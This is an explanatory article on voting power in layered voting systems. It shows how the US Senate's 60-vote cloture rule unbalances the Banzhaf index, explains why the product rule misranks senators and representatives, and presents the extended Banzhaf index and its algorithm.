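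Calling balance "necessary" is too strong for simple games in general, because the four-voter game is unbalanced and harmless. It is close to right for supermajority bodies, since such a body is harmless under every top rule only if it is balanced. Randolph and colleagues contributed less with the condition itself than with the extended Banzhaf index, which calculates power without requiring balance.

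### A general formula that fails

Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio (2025), in *The Algebraic Structures of Social Organizations*, give an explicit Banzhaf formula for any compound game, balanced or not. They start from what Shapley in 1963 called the aggregation problem, the question of how far a theory can treat a committee, a firm or a party as a single player. To study it, they build compound games one step at a time, replacing one player with a group that plays its own game.

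Suppose a body of k voters replaces voter i in a larger game. For simple games, their formula gives these indices:

- For a voter j inside the new body: (Banzhaf index of i in the larger game) × (Shapley–Shubik index of j in the body) / 2ᵏ⁻¹
- For a voter j outside it: (Banzhaf index of j in the larger game) / 2ᵏ⁻¹

The formula, which also appears in the April 2026 version, is wrong. If two voters must agree and one of them is replaced by a pair who must also agree with each other, the result is unanimity among three voters, so each has an index of 1/4. The formula gives 1/4 to the remaining original voter but only 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 to each member of the pair, although all three have the same role.

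The formula also fails when every body is balanced. In the town council with a mayor, a treasurer and a committee of three, the mayor's index is 1/2 and each committee member's is 1/4, but the formula gives 1/8 and 1/24.

The derivation has two mistakes. One is that it equates the usual definition of the Banzhaf index with a sum of coefficients from the multilinear extension. It adds the coefficients of every term that contains the voter and divides the total by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of voters in the game. For three-voter majority, the polynomial is ab + ac + bc − 2abc, and the coefficients of the terms containing a are 1, 1 and −2. These add up to zero, so the formula gives 0, but A's index is 1/2. The correct calculation divides each coefficient by 2ˢ⁻¹, where s is the number of voters in that term, and then adds the results to get 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/4 = 1/2.

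The other mistake is in the proof. When a term contains several members of the new body, the proof divides the count among them instead of counting each in full. This division introduces the Shapley–Shubik index into the formula and explains the wrong answer for the pair.

Their rule for combining the games is sound, however, and it leads to a correct formula. If the other voters in the larger game are individuals, each of them says yes with probability 1/2, so the product rule holds for everyone inside the new body. A voter outside it has the index

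(1 − p) × (index if the body always says no) + p × (index if the body always says yes)

where p is the body's passage probability. In the example with the pair, p is 1/4. The outside voter has no power if the pair says no and decides the outcome if it says yes, so the index is 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. Each member of the pair has 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so all three voters are equal, as they should be. Before the pair replaced a single voter, the outside voter's index was 1/2. Treating the pair as one player would therefore give the right power for its own members and twice the correct power for the voter outside.

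## How does the 60-vote rule unbalance the Senate?

For about 94% of all possible coalitions of US senators, neither the coalition nor its complement has the 60 votes needed to end debate. In a three-person body that requires unanimity, neither side can win in 75% of cases. The Senate is therefore very far from balanced, although a 60% requirement sounds modest.

### Unlimited debate and cloture

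Senate rules set no general limit on how long senators may debate a bill, so its opponents can try to prevent a vote by prolonging debate, which is called a *filibuster*. In September 1789, during the Senate's first session, William Maclay of Pennsylvania wrote in his diary that the Virginians meant to "talk away the time" on a bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*. The early Senate had a procedure for ending debate by simple majority, but a rule change removed it in 1806, as Mesa notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.

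For more than a century after that, the Senate had no formal way to force a vote. In 1917, at the urging of President Woodrow Wilson, it adopted a rule, now Rule XXII, that allowed two-thirds of the senators voting to limit debate, a procedure called *cloture*. The Senate first invoked cloture in 1919, on the Treaty of Versailles, but did so only five times in the following four decades. Southern senators filibustered civil rights bills, including some against lynching, and the Senate did not overcome a filibuster to pass a major civil rights bill until 1964.

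In 1949 the Senate raised the threshold for cloture to two-thirds of the entire membership, and in 1959 it returned to two-thirds of those present and voting, as the political scientist Gregory Wawro (2010) recounted in testimony to the Senate Rules Committee. In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths of all senators "duly chosen and sworn", which is 60 votes if there are no vacancies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate*. With one vacancy, three-fifths of 99 is 59.4, so the requirement is still 60. With two, it falls to 59.

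The present threshold is based on the number of members instead of votes cast, so an absent senator has the same effect as one who votes no. A simple game therefore models cloture quite well, even though it leaves out abstention. It would have fitted the 1917 rule less well, because an opponent who stayed away made cloture easier.

To get a cloture vote, 16 senators file a motion, and the Senate usually votes on it two session days later. If the motion succeeds, the Senate can spend at most 30 more hours on the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills can face at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. A bill may therefore need 60 votes twice before a final simple-majority vote. If every senator votes the same way each time, these hurdles amount to a single 60-vote requirement.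 The model assumes this, so it leaves out senators who vote to end debate and then vote against the bill.

Some matters need only a simple majority. Democrats ended the 60-vote threshold for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, do not need cloture because the law already limits debate on them. Congress used this process for major tax laws in 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process*. Changing the Senate's standing rules is harder than passing an ordinary bill because cloture then requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting.

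### The threshold in December 2026

Most legislation still needed 60 votes at the start of December 2026, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*. But the Senate had widened the exceptions in 2025.

In May 2025 the Senate extended the reach of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn federal agencies' rules without facing a filibuster. Republicans wanted to use the law against waivers that allowed California to set its own vehicle emissions standards. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that such waivers were not rules, but the Environmental Protection Agency submitted them to Congress as rules. The Senate cleared the way for the faster procedure in two votes of 51 to 46. Reynolds's *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act* describes this as another step in a "slow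 march to majority rule".

In September 2025 the Senate allowed a simple majority to confirm many nominees together. This applies to most executive branch posts, but not to federal judges or to 21 senior positions such as Secretary of State. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes the votes on 11 September. A cloture motion on the first group of nominees won 52 votes to 47 but failed because it needed 60. A majority then overturned the presiding officer's ruling that the threshold was three-fifths. This created a different simple game, in which a coalition of almost the same size won the second cloture vote that day by 53 to 43.

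A majority could lower the threshold for legislation in the same way. President Donald Trump pressed Senate Republicans to do so in 2026 to pass an elections bill, the SAVE America Act, but Majority Leader John Thune said repeatedly that he lacked the votes. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026) recorded two cloture votes on 26 March that failed with 53 in favour and 47 against, one on an amendment connected with that bill and one on taking up a homeland security spending bill. Later in the same sitting, the Senate passed an amended version of the spending bill by voice vote, which was possible because senators need cloture only when someone is holding up a bill.

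The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 seats from January 2027, four short of the threshold. According to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), they would need 51 of their own votes to abolish the filibuster, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favour. At least four members of the Democratic caucus have publicly opposed abolition. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not committed either way.

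*Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"* (Krakoff, 2026) describes a more limited proposal, made in October 2026 by Steve Daines, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat. The proposal would keep the cloture vote before final passage but abolish cloture votes on nominations, amendments and motions to take up a bill. Bipartisan bills that had cleared a committee could pass by simple majority. According to Mesa, the plan itself needs 67 votes.

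The calculations below take the 60-vote threshold as fixed, although 51 senators could change it.

### Sixty of 100 as a simple game

If each of 100 senators votes by a fair coin flip, all 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions are equally likely. C(100, k) of them have exactly k members, so the passage probability is

p = [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0284

A coalition loses to its complement only if it has 40 members or fewer, which leaves the other senators with at least 60. By symmetry, the probability of this is also 0.0284. The remaining coalitions have between 41 and 59 members, and so do their complements.

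| Senators voting yes | Share of all coalitions | The coalition | All other senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 2.84% | loses | win |
| 41 to 59 | 94.31% | loses | lose |
| 60 to 100 | 2.84% | wins | lose |

The middle row is so large because 100 coin flips rarely produce a lopsided result. The number of yes votes averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 votes is two standard deviations above the average. If senators voted by coin flip, about one bill in 35 would pass.

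A three-fifths rule has a much weaker effect on a small body. In a committee of ten that needs six votes, both sides lose only in a five–five split, which is about 25% of coalitions. This share rises with size because the typical margin grows only with the square root of the number of voters, while the margin needed for three-fifths grows in proportion to that number.

A senator is critical when exactly 59 of the other 99 vote yes:

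B = C(99, 59) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0130

Under simple majority, a senator is critical when exactly 50 of the others vote yes, so each senator's index is C(99, 50) / 2⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0796, or about one vote in 13. The 60-vote rule cuts the index to about a sixth of that, or one vote in 77.

The older threshold was two-thirds of senators voting, or 67 votes if all 100 vote. At 67 votes, the passage probability is about 0.00044 and each senator's index is about 0.00031. Lowering the requirement to 60 multiplies the passage probability by about 65 and each senator's index by about 42.

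Actual senators mostly vote with their parties, so their success rates are very different.

### Ties and the vice president

Simple majority rule among 100 senators is also unbalanced, because neither side wins in a 50–50 split. These splits make up 7.96% of coalitions, so the passage probability is 0.460 instead of 1/2.

The vice president's casting vote removes this imbalance. A bill then passes with 51 senators in favour, or with 50 and the vice president. This is the same game as a majority vote among 101 equal voters, because even if the vice president always voted, that vote would change the result only when the senators split 50–50. A tie is impossible with 101 voters, so the game is balanced.

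The vice president's casting vote does not change the senators' indices. A senator is now critical when the other 100 voters (99 senators and the vice president) split evenly, which has probability C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰, again 0.0796. The vice president is critical when the 100 senators split evenly, and so has the same index as a senator despite voting only in ties.

The vice president has no power on a cloture vote that needs 60, because a casting vote in a 50–50 tie would bring the supporters only to 51. The casting vote therefore balances the Senate for nominations and reconciliation bills, but not for ordinary legislation.

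### The same index under a 41-vote rule

Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, any 41 senators can block a bill, because the others have at most 59 votes. Under the dual of this rule, 41 votes would be enough to pass a bill.

A voter has the same Banzhaf index in a game and in its dual, so each senator's index would still be 0.0130 under a 41-vote rule. A senator would be critical when exactly 40 of the other 99 voted yes, which is as likely as exactly 59 voting yes, the condition under the 60-vote rule.

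If each senator voted by coin flip, the Senate would pass 97.2% of bills under the 41-vote rule and 2.8% under the 60-vote rule. Under the 41-vote rule, 41 senators could pass a bill and the other 59 could repeal it the next day. Yet the Banzhaf index is the same under both rules, because it counts how often a senator's vote decides the outcome, whether that vote passes the bill or defeats it. A calculation that combines the Senate with the House and the president needs the passage probability as well as the index.

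### Power to prevent and power to initiate

In 1971, Coleman separated the two kinds of influence that the Banzhaf index combines. A voter's *power to prevent action* is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the voter left, or the chance that the voter could have stopped a proposal that passed. A voter's *power to initiate action* is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the voter joined, or the chance that the voter could have rescued a proposal that failed.

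Both measures start from the same count. Every time a voter is critical, there is a losing coalition without the voter and a winning coalition with the voter added. In a body of n voters, this happens B × 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. Dividing by the number of winning coalitions, p × 2ⁿ, gives the first measure, and dividing by the number of losing coalitions, (1 − p) × 2ⁿ, gives the second:

power to prevent = B / 2p

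power to initiate = B / 2(1 − p)

If p is 1/2, as it is in every balanced game, both denominators equal 1 and both measures equal the Banzhaf index. Under the 60-vote rule they are far apart:

power to prevent = 0.01301 / (2 × 0.02844) ≈ 0.229

power to initiate = 0.01301 / (2 × 0.97156) ≈ 0.0067

The first is about 34 times the second, which is the ratio of losing coalitions to winning ones.

| Votes needed | Passage probability | Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
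|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.972 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.229 |
| 51, ties fail | 0.460 | 0.0796 | 0.0865 | 0.0737 |
| 51, vice president breaks ties | 0.500 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| 60 | 0.0284 | 0.0130 | 0.229 | 0.0067 |
| 67 | 0.00044 | 0.00031 | 0.357 | 0.00016 |

A senator's power to prevent action under the 60-vote rule equals the power to initiate it under a 41-vote rule, and vice versa. Moving from a simple majority to 60 votes nearly triples a senator's power to prevent action, from 0.080 to 0.229, and cuts the power to initiate it to about a twelfth. The Banzhaf index also falls, which on its own would suggest that the filibuster simply weakens every senator.

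The figure of 0.229 is the share of winning coalitions that a given senator could defeat by switching sides, assuming that senators vote by flipping coins. Of the coalitions with at least 60 members, 38% have exactly 60, and a given senator belongs to 60% of those, so the share is 0.38 × 0.60, or about 0.229. In practice, a bill with broad support can pass by a wide margin, and then no single senator could have stopped it. The figure therefore does not mean that one senator could stop 23% of the bills the Senate actually passes.

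The Banzhaf index is the *harmonic mean* of Coleman's two measures for any voter with some power. The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Here the reciprocals are 2p/B and 2(1 − p)/B, which add up to 2/B. Their average is 1/B, so the harmonic mean is B. Because p cancels in the sum, this holds whether or not the rule is balanced.

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never more than twice the smaller one. Under the 60-vote rule, the two measures are 0.229 and 0.0067. Their ordinary average is about 0.118, but their harmonic mean is only 0.013. In a very unbalanced body, the Banzhaf index is therefore close to twice the smaller measure and reveals very little about the larger one.

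### Satisfaction and voting records

Heard and Swartz's *Extended Voting Measures* defines a power to initiate and a power to prevent as conditional probabilities and gives the same harmonic-mean formula. When all combinations of votes are equally likely, these are Coleman's two measures. The paper also notes that Coleman's indices are proportional to the Banzhaf index. This holds for voters under a single rule, because each index uses the same divisor for every voter. Coleman's measures therefore rank the voters within one body as the Banzhaf index does, but they change comparisons between rules.

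They also discuss *satisfaction indices*, their name for a voter's probability of being on the winning side. One version covers all proposals, another only those that pass, and a third only those that fail. The last two follow the same formula as the first, with the power to prevent or the power to initiate in place of the Banzhaf index. For a senator under the 60-vote rule, the results are:

- For all bills: 1/2 + 0.0130/2 ≈ 0.507
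- For bills that pass: 1/2 + 0.229/2 ≈ 0.614
- For bills that fail: 1/2 + 0.0067/2 ≈ 0.503

A senator who flips a coin is on the winning side for 61% of the bills that pass but barely half of those that fail. This is because a bill needs at least 60 supporters to pass, while most failed bills have close to 50 senators on each side.

Heard and Swartz mainly wanted to replace the coin flips with probabilities estimated from past votes, and they applied the method to the Supreme Court of Canada. They argue that satisfaction may be a better measure than the Banzhaf index for this purpose. Suppose that five people decide by majority and four of them almost always agree. The four control every decision, but if any one of them switched sides, the other three would still win. Each of the four would therefore have a Banzhaf index close to zero when it is calculated from the voting record, but a satisfaction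 close to 1.

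## What does the product rule get wrong about Congress under the filibuster?

The Senate's imbalance causes the product rule to give wrong results when the Senate is one of several bodies that must agree to make a law. The rule ranks a member of the House of Representatives above a senator, although a senator has about six times as much power. The imbalance causes no error when the Senate is studied on its own, because a single body has no layers to multiply across.

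### A bill that needs both chambers and the president

Suppose a bill becomes law if at least 218 of the 435 representatives, at least 60 of the 100 senators and the president all support it. Suppose also that everyone votes and Congress cannot override a veto. The vice president has no role because a tie-breaking vote cannot help a bill reach 60 votes.

This is a compound game with three member bodies: the House, the Senate and the president, who is a body of one. The top rule requires all three to approve. Each body is critical in the top rule only when the other two approve, which is one of the four ways those two can vote, so each has an index of 1/4.

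Within the House, a representative is critical when exactly 217 of the other 434 vote yes, which has probability C(434, 217) / 2⁴³⁴ ≈ 0.0383. The House is balanced because it has an odd number of members and decides by simple majority.

| Body | Passage probability | Index of a member within the body |
|---|---|---|
| House, 218 of 435 | 0.5 | 0.03828 |
| Senate, 60 of 100 | 0.02844 | 0.01301 |
| President | 0.5 | 1 |

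The product rule multiplies each figure in the last column by 1/4. The correct formula multiplies it by the passage probabilities of the other two bodies:

senator = 0.01301 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00325

representative = 0.03828 × 0.02844 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00054

president = 1 × 0.5 × 0.02844 ≈ 0.0142

| Voter | Product rule | Correct index | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 0.00325 | 0.00325 | none |
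| Representative | 0.00957 | 0.00054 | 17.6 times |
| President | 0.25 | 0.0142 | 17.6 times |

The product rule gets the senators' figure right because the House and the president each approve half of all bills. It overstates the figures for the representatives and the president because both depend on the probability that the Senate passes a bill, which the rule sets at 0.5 instead of 0.02844, or about one in 35. Both figures are therefore too high by a factor of 0.5 / 0.02844 ≈ 17.6.

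Under the product rule, the president decides the fate of one bill in four. This is impossible, because a president can decide a bill's fate only if both chambers have passed it, and under coin-flip voting they pass about one bill in 70.

### The reversed ranking

A senator has 6.0 times the power of a representative, but the product rule gives a representative 2.9 times the power of a senator. Because the rule gives both chambers the same second factor, it compares members only by how likely they are to swing their own chamber. Representatives are more likely to do so, even though there are more of them, because an even split is far more likely in a coin-flip vote than a 59–40 split. But a representative who swings the House usually doesn't change the outcome, because the Senate has blocked the bill.

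The product rule also overstates the president's power relative to a senator's. It gives a ratio of 77, but the correct ratio is 4.4. It gives the correct ratio of the president's power to a representative's, 26, because it overstates both by the same factor.

The size of the error depends on the Senate's threshold:

| Votes needed in the Senate | Senator | Representative | Correct ratio, senator to representative | Ratio by the product rule |
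|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, vice president breaks ties | 0.0199 | 0.00957 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 51, ties fail | 0.0199 | 0.00881 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 0.00325 | 0.00054 | 6.0 | 0.34 |
| 67 | 0.000078 | 0.0000084 | 9.3 | 0.008 |

With a casting vote the Senate is balanced, so the product rule is exact. This case applies to budget reconciliation bills.

As the threshold rises, a senator's power relative to a representative's increases, but the product rule shows it falling. Once the threshold reaches 57 votes, the rule gives representatives more power than senators. At 67 votes, it gives a representative 123 times the power of a senator, although the senator actually has nine times the power of the representative.

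The product rule gives a representative a power of 0.00957 at every Senate threshold, because the calculation does not use the Senate's internal rule. The figure would be the same even if the Senate required all 100 votes and almost nothing could pass. The product rule also gives identical results for a 60-vote Senate and a 41-vote one. With a 41-vote threshold, the Senate would approve 97% of bills, and a representative really would have more power than a senator, by a factor of 5.7.

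### Why senators lose power and still gain on everyone else

The 60-vote rule lowers every index in the system compared with a simple majority and a casting vote. The indices of representatives and the president fall most, because their votes matter only when the Senate approves a bill, and the probability of that falls by a factor of 17.6. A senator's index falls by a factor of only 6.1, because when the Senate does reach 60 votes, it usually does so narrowly, which makes each supporter more likely to be critical.

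Coleman's power to prevent action, the chance that a voter could have stopped a proposal that passed, makes this exact. Multiplying and dividing the correct formula by the passage probability of the voter's own body gives

index in the whole system = 2 × (chance that the bill becomes law) × (voter's power to prevent within their own body)

The chance that a bill becomes law is the same for every voter, 0.02844 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0071, so voters rank by their power to prevent. This is 1 for the president, 0.229 for a senator and 0.038 for a representative. The 60-vote rule raises the senators' figure and doesn't change the other two. It also cuts the chance of a bill becoming law from 1/8 to about 1/141, so all the absolute indices fall.

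A footnote in Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, states this pattern as a general rule for systems in which every component must approve. A component that becomes easier to block gains a larger share of the total power. Shapley and Shubik meant the rule for their own index, but the Banzhaf figures follow it here too. Raising the Senate's threshold from a simple majority with a casting vote to 60 votes increases the senators' share of the sum of all indices from 31% to 56%. The representatives' share falls from 65% to 41%, and the president's from 3.9% to 2.5%. The sum itself falls from 6.4 to 0.58, so the senators have a larger share of a much smaller total.

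The House could respond by raising its own threshold. If it required 266 votes, about 61%, representatives would have slightly more power than senators under the 60-vote rule. But if each representative voted by coin flip, the House would then pass only about two bills in a million, so the indices of senators and the president would also fall sharply.

### Published rankings

The correct order places the president above a senator and a senator above a representative under every index in a large family that includes Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik. Powers (2019) proved this in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* for any Senate threshold from 51 to 100, so the result covers the filibuster.

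For each coalition size, the proof counts the winning coalitions of that size in which a given player is critical. Every index in the family is a weighted sum of these counts, with nonnegative weights. So a player with a higher count than another at every size also has a higher value under every index.

With a 60-vote Senate, the smallest winning coalitions have 279 members: 60 senators, 218 representatives and the president. Every member is critical, and a given senator belongs to 60% of these coalitions while a given representative belongs to 50.1%, so senators start with a modest lead. In larger coalitions, a senator is critical only if the extra members are all representatives, and a representative is critical only if the extra members are all senators. The House has many more members to spare, so the senators' lead grows with coalition size. Since representatives never lead at any size,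 no choice of weights for the coalition sizes could produce the product rule's ranking.

Powers also includes the vice president. Under simple majority, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices both rank the four offices, from most to least powerful, as president, senator, vice president and representative. Under the 60-vote rule, the vice president has no power and ranks last.

Adopting a higher quota can lower the absolute Banzhaf index of a chamber's members, as it does for senators. Powers remarks that members can increase their power by adopting a higher quota, which is true of their rank against the other chamber.

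In *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) give a formula for chambers that must all agree. It multiplies the number of ways a member can be critical in their own chamber by the number of winning coalitions in each of the others. This is the correct formula, written with counts instead of probabilities. For a House that needs 218 votes and a Senate that needs 51, with no casting vote, they calculate that a senator has 2.259 times the power of a representative. Replacing 51 with 60 in the same formula raises the ratio to 5.98.

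They compare 2.259 with a ratio of 2.200 from a textbook by Taylor and Pacelli, who include the president and the veto override. They call their own figure approximate because it leaves the president out, but it is more accurate than 2.200, which comes from rounded indices. Taylor and Pacelli's indices, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.038 for the president, 0.0033 for a senator and 0.0015 for a representative, and 2.200 is 0.0033 divided by 0.0015. With more decimal places, the indices are 0.00329 for a senator and 0.00146 for a representative, and the ratio is again 2.259.

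Adding a second chamber that must also agree does not change the ratios between the Banzhaf indices of the first chamber's members. Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998) showed in *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power* that it can reverse which of two members ranks as more powerful under the Shapley–Shubik, Deegan–Packel and Johnston indices. This reversal does not arise in the Senate, because all senators have equal power within it.

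### The veto override

Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A smallest winning coalition under the filibuster therefore consists of either 60 senators, 218 representatives and the president, or 67 senators and 290 representatives without the president.

A chamber can therefore no longer be replaced by one player who says yes or no. Suppose 300 representatives support a bill. If the president also supports it, it passes with either 62 or 70 senators, but overriding a veto takes 67, so 62 would not be enough. The Senate therefore has three possible results: fewer than 60 votes, 60 to 66, and 67 or more. The House also has three, with the dividing lines at 218 and 290. The proof of the product rule gives each body a single passage probability, but here each chamber would need two. The correct formula fails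 for the same reason.

The calculation can still be split according to the president's vote. If the president says yes, the thresholds are 60 and 218. If the president says no, they are 67 and 290. In each case the chambers are ordinary yes-or-no bodies, and the correct formula applies to them. A senator's index is the average of the two results:

B(senator) = ½ × (0.01301 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.00031 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.00325

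The second term is negligible because the probability that 435 coin flips produce 290 yes votes is 1.6 in a trillion. For the president, the override removes the cases in which both chambers reach two-thirds, which have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The earlier tables are therefore correct to every digit shown, with or without the override.

Rushdi and Rushdi also calculate the ratio of a senator's power to a representative's when the president casts a veto, and find 1.056. This ratio covers only the second case of the split, which has almost no weight in the overall index.

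Real overrides are much more common than the coin-flip model implies. The political scientists McCarty and Poole counted 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 to 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7%. In the model, Congress would override about five in 100 trillion vetoes of bills that had passed both chambers. Leaving the override out makes no difference to the Banzhaf index, but only because legislators who vote by coin flip hardly ever form large majorities.

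### The voters who elect senators

Even with the filibuster, the calculation could be extended to voters if each senator had a separate electorate. Suppose there are 100 electorates that do not overlap, each with an odd number of voters, and each senator votes as the majority of their electorate wishes. Every senator would then vote yes with probability 1/2. A voter's index would be their index within the electorate times 0.00325, the senator's correct index in the whole system. The Senate's 60-vote rule would now be part of the top rule, and the product rule works even when the top rule is unbalanced.

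Each state's voters elect two senators. If both always voted with their state's majority, the Senate would consist of 50 blocs of two votes, and ending debate would take 30 states. A state would be critical when exactly 29 of the other 49 voted yes, which has probability C(49, 29) / 2⁴⁹ ≈ 0.050. Applying the product rule to each senator separately and adding the results would replace this with 2 × 0.0130 = 0.026, about half as much. Paired votes make lopsided results more common, so the Senate would reach 60 votes in 10% of cases, compared with 3% if senators voted independently, and a state would be decisive more often.

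This error is in the opposite direction to the one in the district plan for the Electoral College, but both arise because one vote counts in two places. According to Miller, Edelman showed in 2004 that adding can be correct if people cast separate and independent votes for their district and at-large representatives. Miller objects that voters choosing between two outcomes have no reason to split their votes.

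The same people elect both the House and the Senate. If representatives and senators all followed majority opinion in their constituencies, a bill popular enough to pass one chamber would be more likely to pass the other. The chambers' decisions would not be independent, so even the formula that is correct for independent chambers, which multiplies their passage probabilities, would give the wrong answer.

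## How does the extended Banzhaf index repair the calculation?

The *extended Banzhaf index*, or EBPI, is the probability that a body's decision settles the outcome when each of the other bodies approves with the probability implied by its own rules. Multiplying the extended indices at every layer gives a voter's true Banzhaf index, whether or not the bodies are balanced. Randolph and colleagues announced this result without the formula in a 2024 conference abstract, then published the formula in a full version in January 2025.

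### Counting the coalitions behind each decision

The ordinary Banzhaf index of a body in the top rule treats every combination of the other bodies' decisions as equally likely. The extended index weights each combination by the number of ways individual voters can produce it. A three-member body that requires unanimity can approve in one way and reject in seven, so its approval has a weight of 1 and its rejection a weight of 7.

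Let ω(j) be the number of winning coalitions among the voters in body j, and λ(j) the number of losing ones. An individual voter counts as a body of one, with ω = λ = 1. For a body b in the top rule,

EBPI(b) = [sum over S of (product of ω(j) for j in S) × (product of λ(j) for j not in S)] / 2ᵐ

Here S runs over the sets of other bodies whose approval is not enough without b but is enough with b, and m is the total number of voters in the other bodies. The numerator is the number of ways those m voters can vote that leave the decision to b.

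In the earlier example, body M decides by majority and body U by unanimity, with three voters in each. If both must approve, M is critical only when U approves, so its extended index is 1/8. If approval by either is enough, M is critical only when U rejects, so its extended index is 7/8. M's ordinary index is 1/2 in both cases. Multiplying 1/8 and 7/8 by 1/2, the index of a member within M, gives that member's correct index in the whole system, which is 1/16 in the first case and 7/16 in the second.

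Dividing ω(j) by the total number of coalitions in body j gives that body's passage probability. The extended index is therefore the second factor of the corrected two-layer formula, written with counts instead of probabilities.

In a balanced system, every body has as many winning coalitions as losing ones. All the sets S then have the same weight, and the formula reduces to the number of these sets divided by 2 once for each of the other bodies, which is the ordinary Banzhaf index. The two indices also agree when all the voters are directly under the top rule, since each voter has one winning coalition and one losing one.

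The extended index is an intermediate figure for calculating the ordinary Banzhaf index, not an alternative measure of voting power, despite its name. It depends on more than the top rule. If U changed its internal rule, M's extended index would change too.

### Why the product is exact

Randolph and colleagues' main theorem is that a voter's Banzhaf index in any layered system equals the product of the extended indices on the path from the voter to the top. As with the product rule, the probabilities multiply because what happens at each layer depends on different people's votes.

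The theorem requires that no voter belong to two bodies and that each body contribute a single yes or no. It therefore doesn't cover two senators who share an electorate, or a chamber with one threshold for passing a bill and another for overriding a veto.

### The algorithm

The calculation goes through the tree twice, first upwards and then downwards.

1. Give each individual voter one winning coalition and one losing coalition.
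2. Work upwards. For each body, go through all the combinations of yes and no among its members. For each combination, multiply together ω for every member that votes yes and λ for every member that votes no. Add the result to the body's ω if the combination wins and to its λ if it loses.
3. Work downwards from the top rule. For each member of each body, calculate the extended index from the counts of the other members.
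4. For each voter, multiply the extended indices on the path from the top.

In the full version, the formulas for the second step contain a slip. They run over the other members of the larger body that a smaller body belongs to, but they should run over the smaller body's own members. The surrounding text describes the count correctly.

For example, suppose 25 voters form five bodies of five. A body approves a proposal if at least four of its members do, and the proposal passes if at least four bodies approve it.

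In each body, five coalitions have four members and one has all five, so ω = 6 and λ = 26. This gives a passage probability of 6/32, or 0.1875.

At the top, a body is critical when exactly three of the other four approve. There are four ways to choose those three, and each has a weight of 6³ × 26 = 5,616. The extended index is therefore

EBPI(body) = (4 × 5,616) / 32⁴ = 22,464 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0214

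Within a body, a voter is critical when exactly three of the other four members vote yes, which happens in 4 of 16 cases. The voter's index in the whole system is

0.25 × 0.0214 ≈ 0.00536

This corresponds to 89,856 of the 2²⁴ ways the other 24 people can vote. The product rule uses 1/4 at both layers and gives 0.0625, which is 11.7 times too high.

Continuing the upward count to the top gives 176,256 winning coalitions for the whole system, about 0.5% of all possible coalitions. Coleman's measures require this number, though the Banzhaf index does not. A given voter is critical in 89,856 of the winning coalitions, so the voter's power to prevent action is 0.51. The voter's power to initiate action is 0.0027.

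Another layer makes the product rule's error much larger. Suppose five such systems, with 125 voters in all, form a larger system that also needs four approvals out of five. Each of the five passes a proposal with probability 0.00525, so for a voter in one of them, the probability that exactly three of the other four approve is 4 × 0.00525³ × 0.99475, or about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. The voter's index falls to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁹, while the product rule gives 1/64, which is about five million times as large.

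### Why one voter's index requires the whole tree

The product rule uses only information about the bodies on the path from the voter to the top. In an unbalanced system, a voter's index also depends on how often the other bodies approve, and therefore on everything beneath them.

If the fifth body in the 25-voter example switches to simple majority while the other four keep their threshold of four votes, the fifth body has 16 winning coalitions and 16 losing ones.

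| Voter | Before the change | After the change | Product rule, before | Product rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of one of the first four bodies | 0.00536 | 0.01154 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Member of the fifth body | 0.00536 | 0.00803 | 0.0625 | 0.0938 |

The first four bodies have not changed their rules, but their members' power more than doubles because the fifth body now approves more often. The fifth body's members gain only 50%. The product rule shows no change for the first four bodies, and it ranks the fifth body's members highest although they have the least power.

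An algorithm that used only a voter's own body and the top rule would not account for this change. In a deeper tree, the relevant change could be several layers down in a distant branch. The calculation for a single voter can skip only the counts of the bodies that contain that voter.

### Running times

Randolph and colleagues compare three methods. In their table, n is the number of voters, d is the number of layers, and K is the number of members in the largest body. The notation O(2ⁿ) means that the number of steps grows no faster than a constant multiple of 2ⁿ.

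| | Checking every coalition | Product rule, balanced systems only | Extended index, any layered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | O(2ⁿ) | O(d2ᴷ) | O(ndK2ᴷ) |
| All voters | O(n2ⁿ) | O(nd2ᴷ) | O(ndK2ᴷ) |

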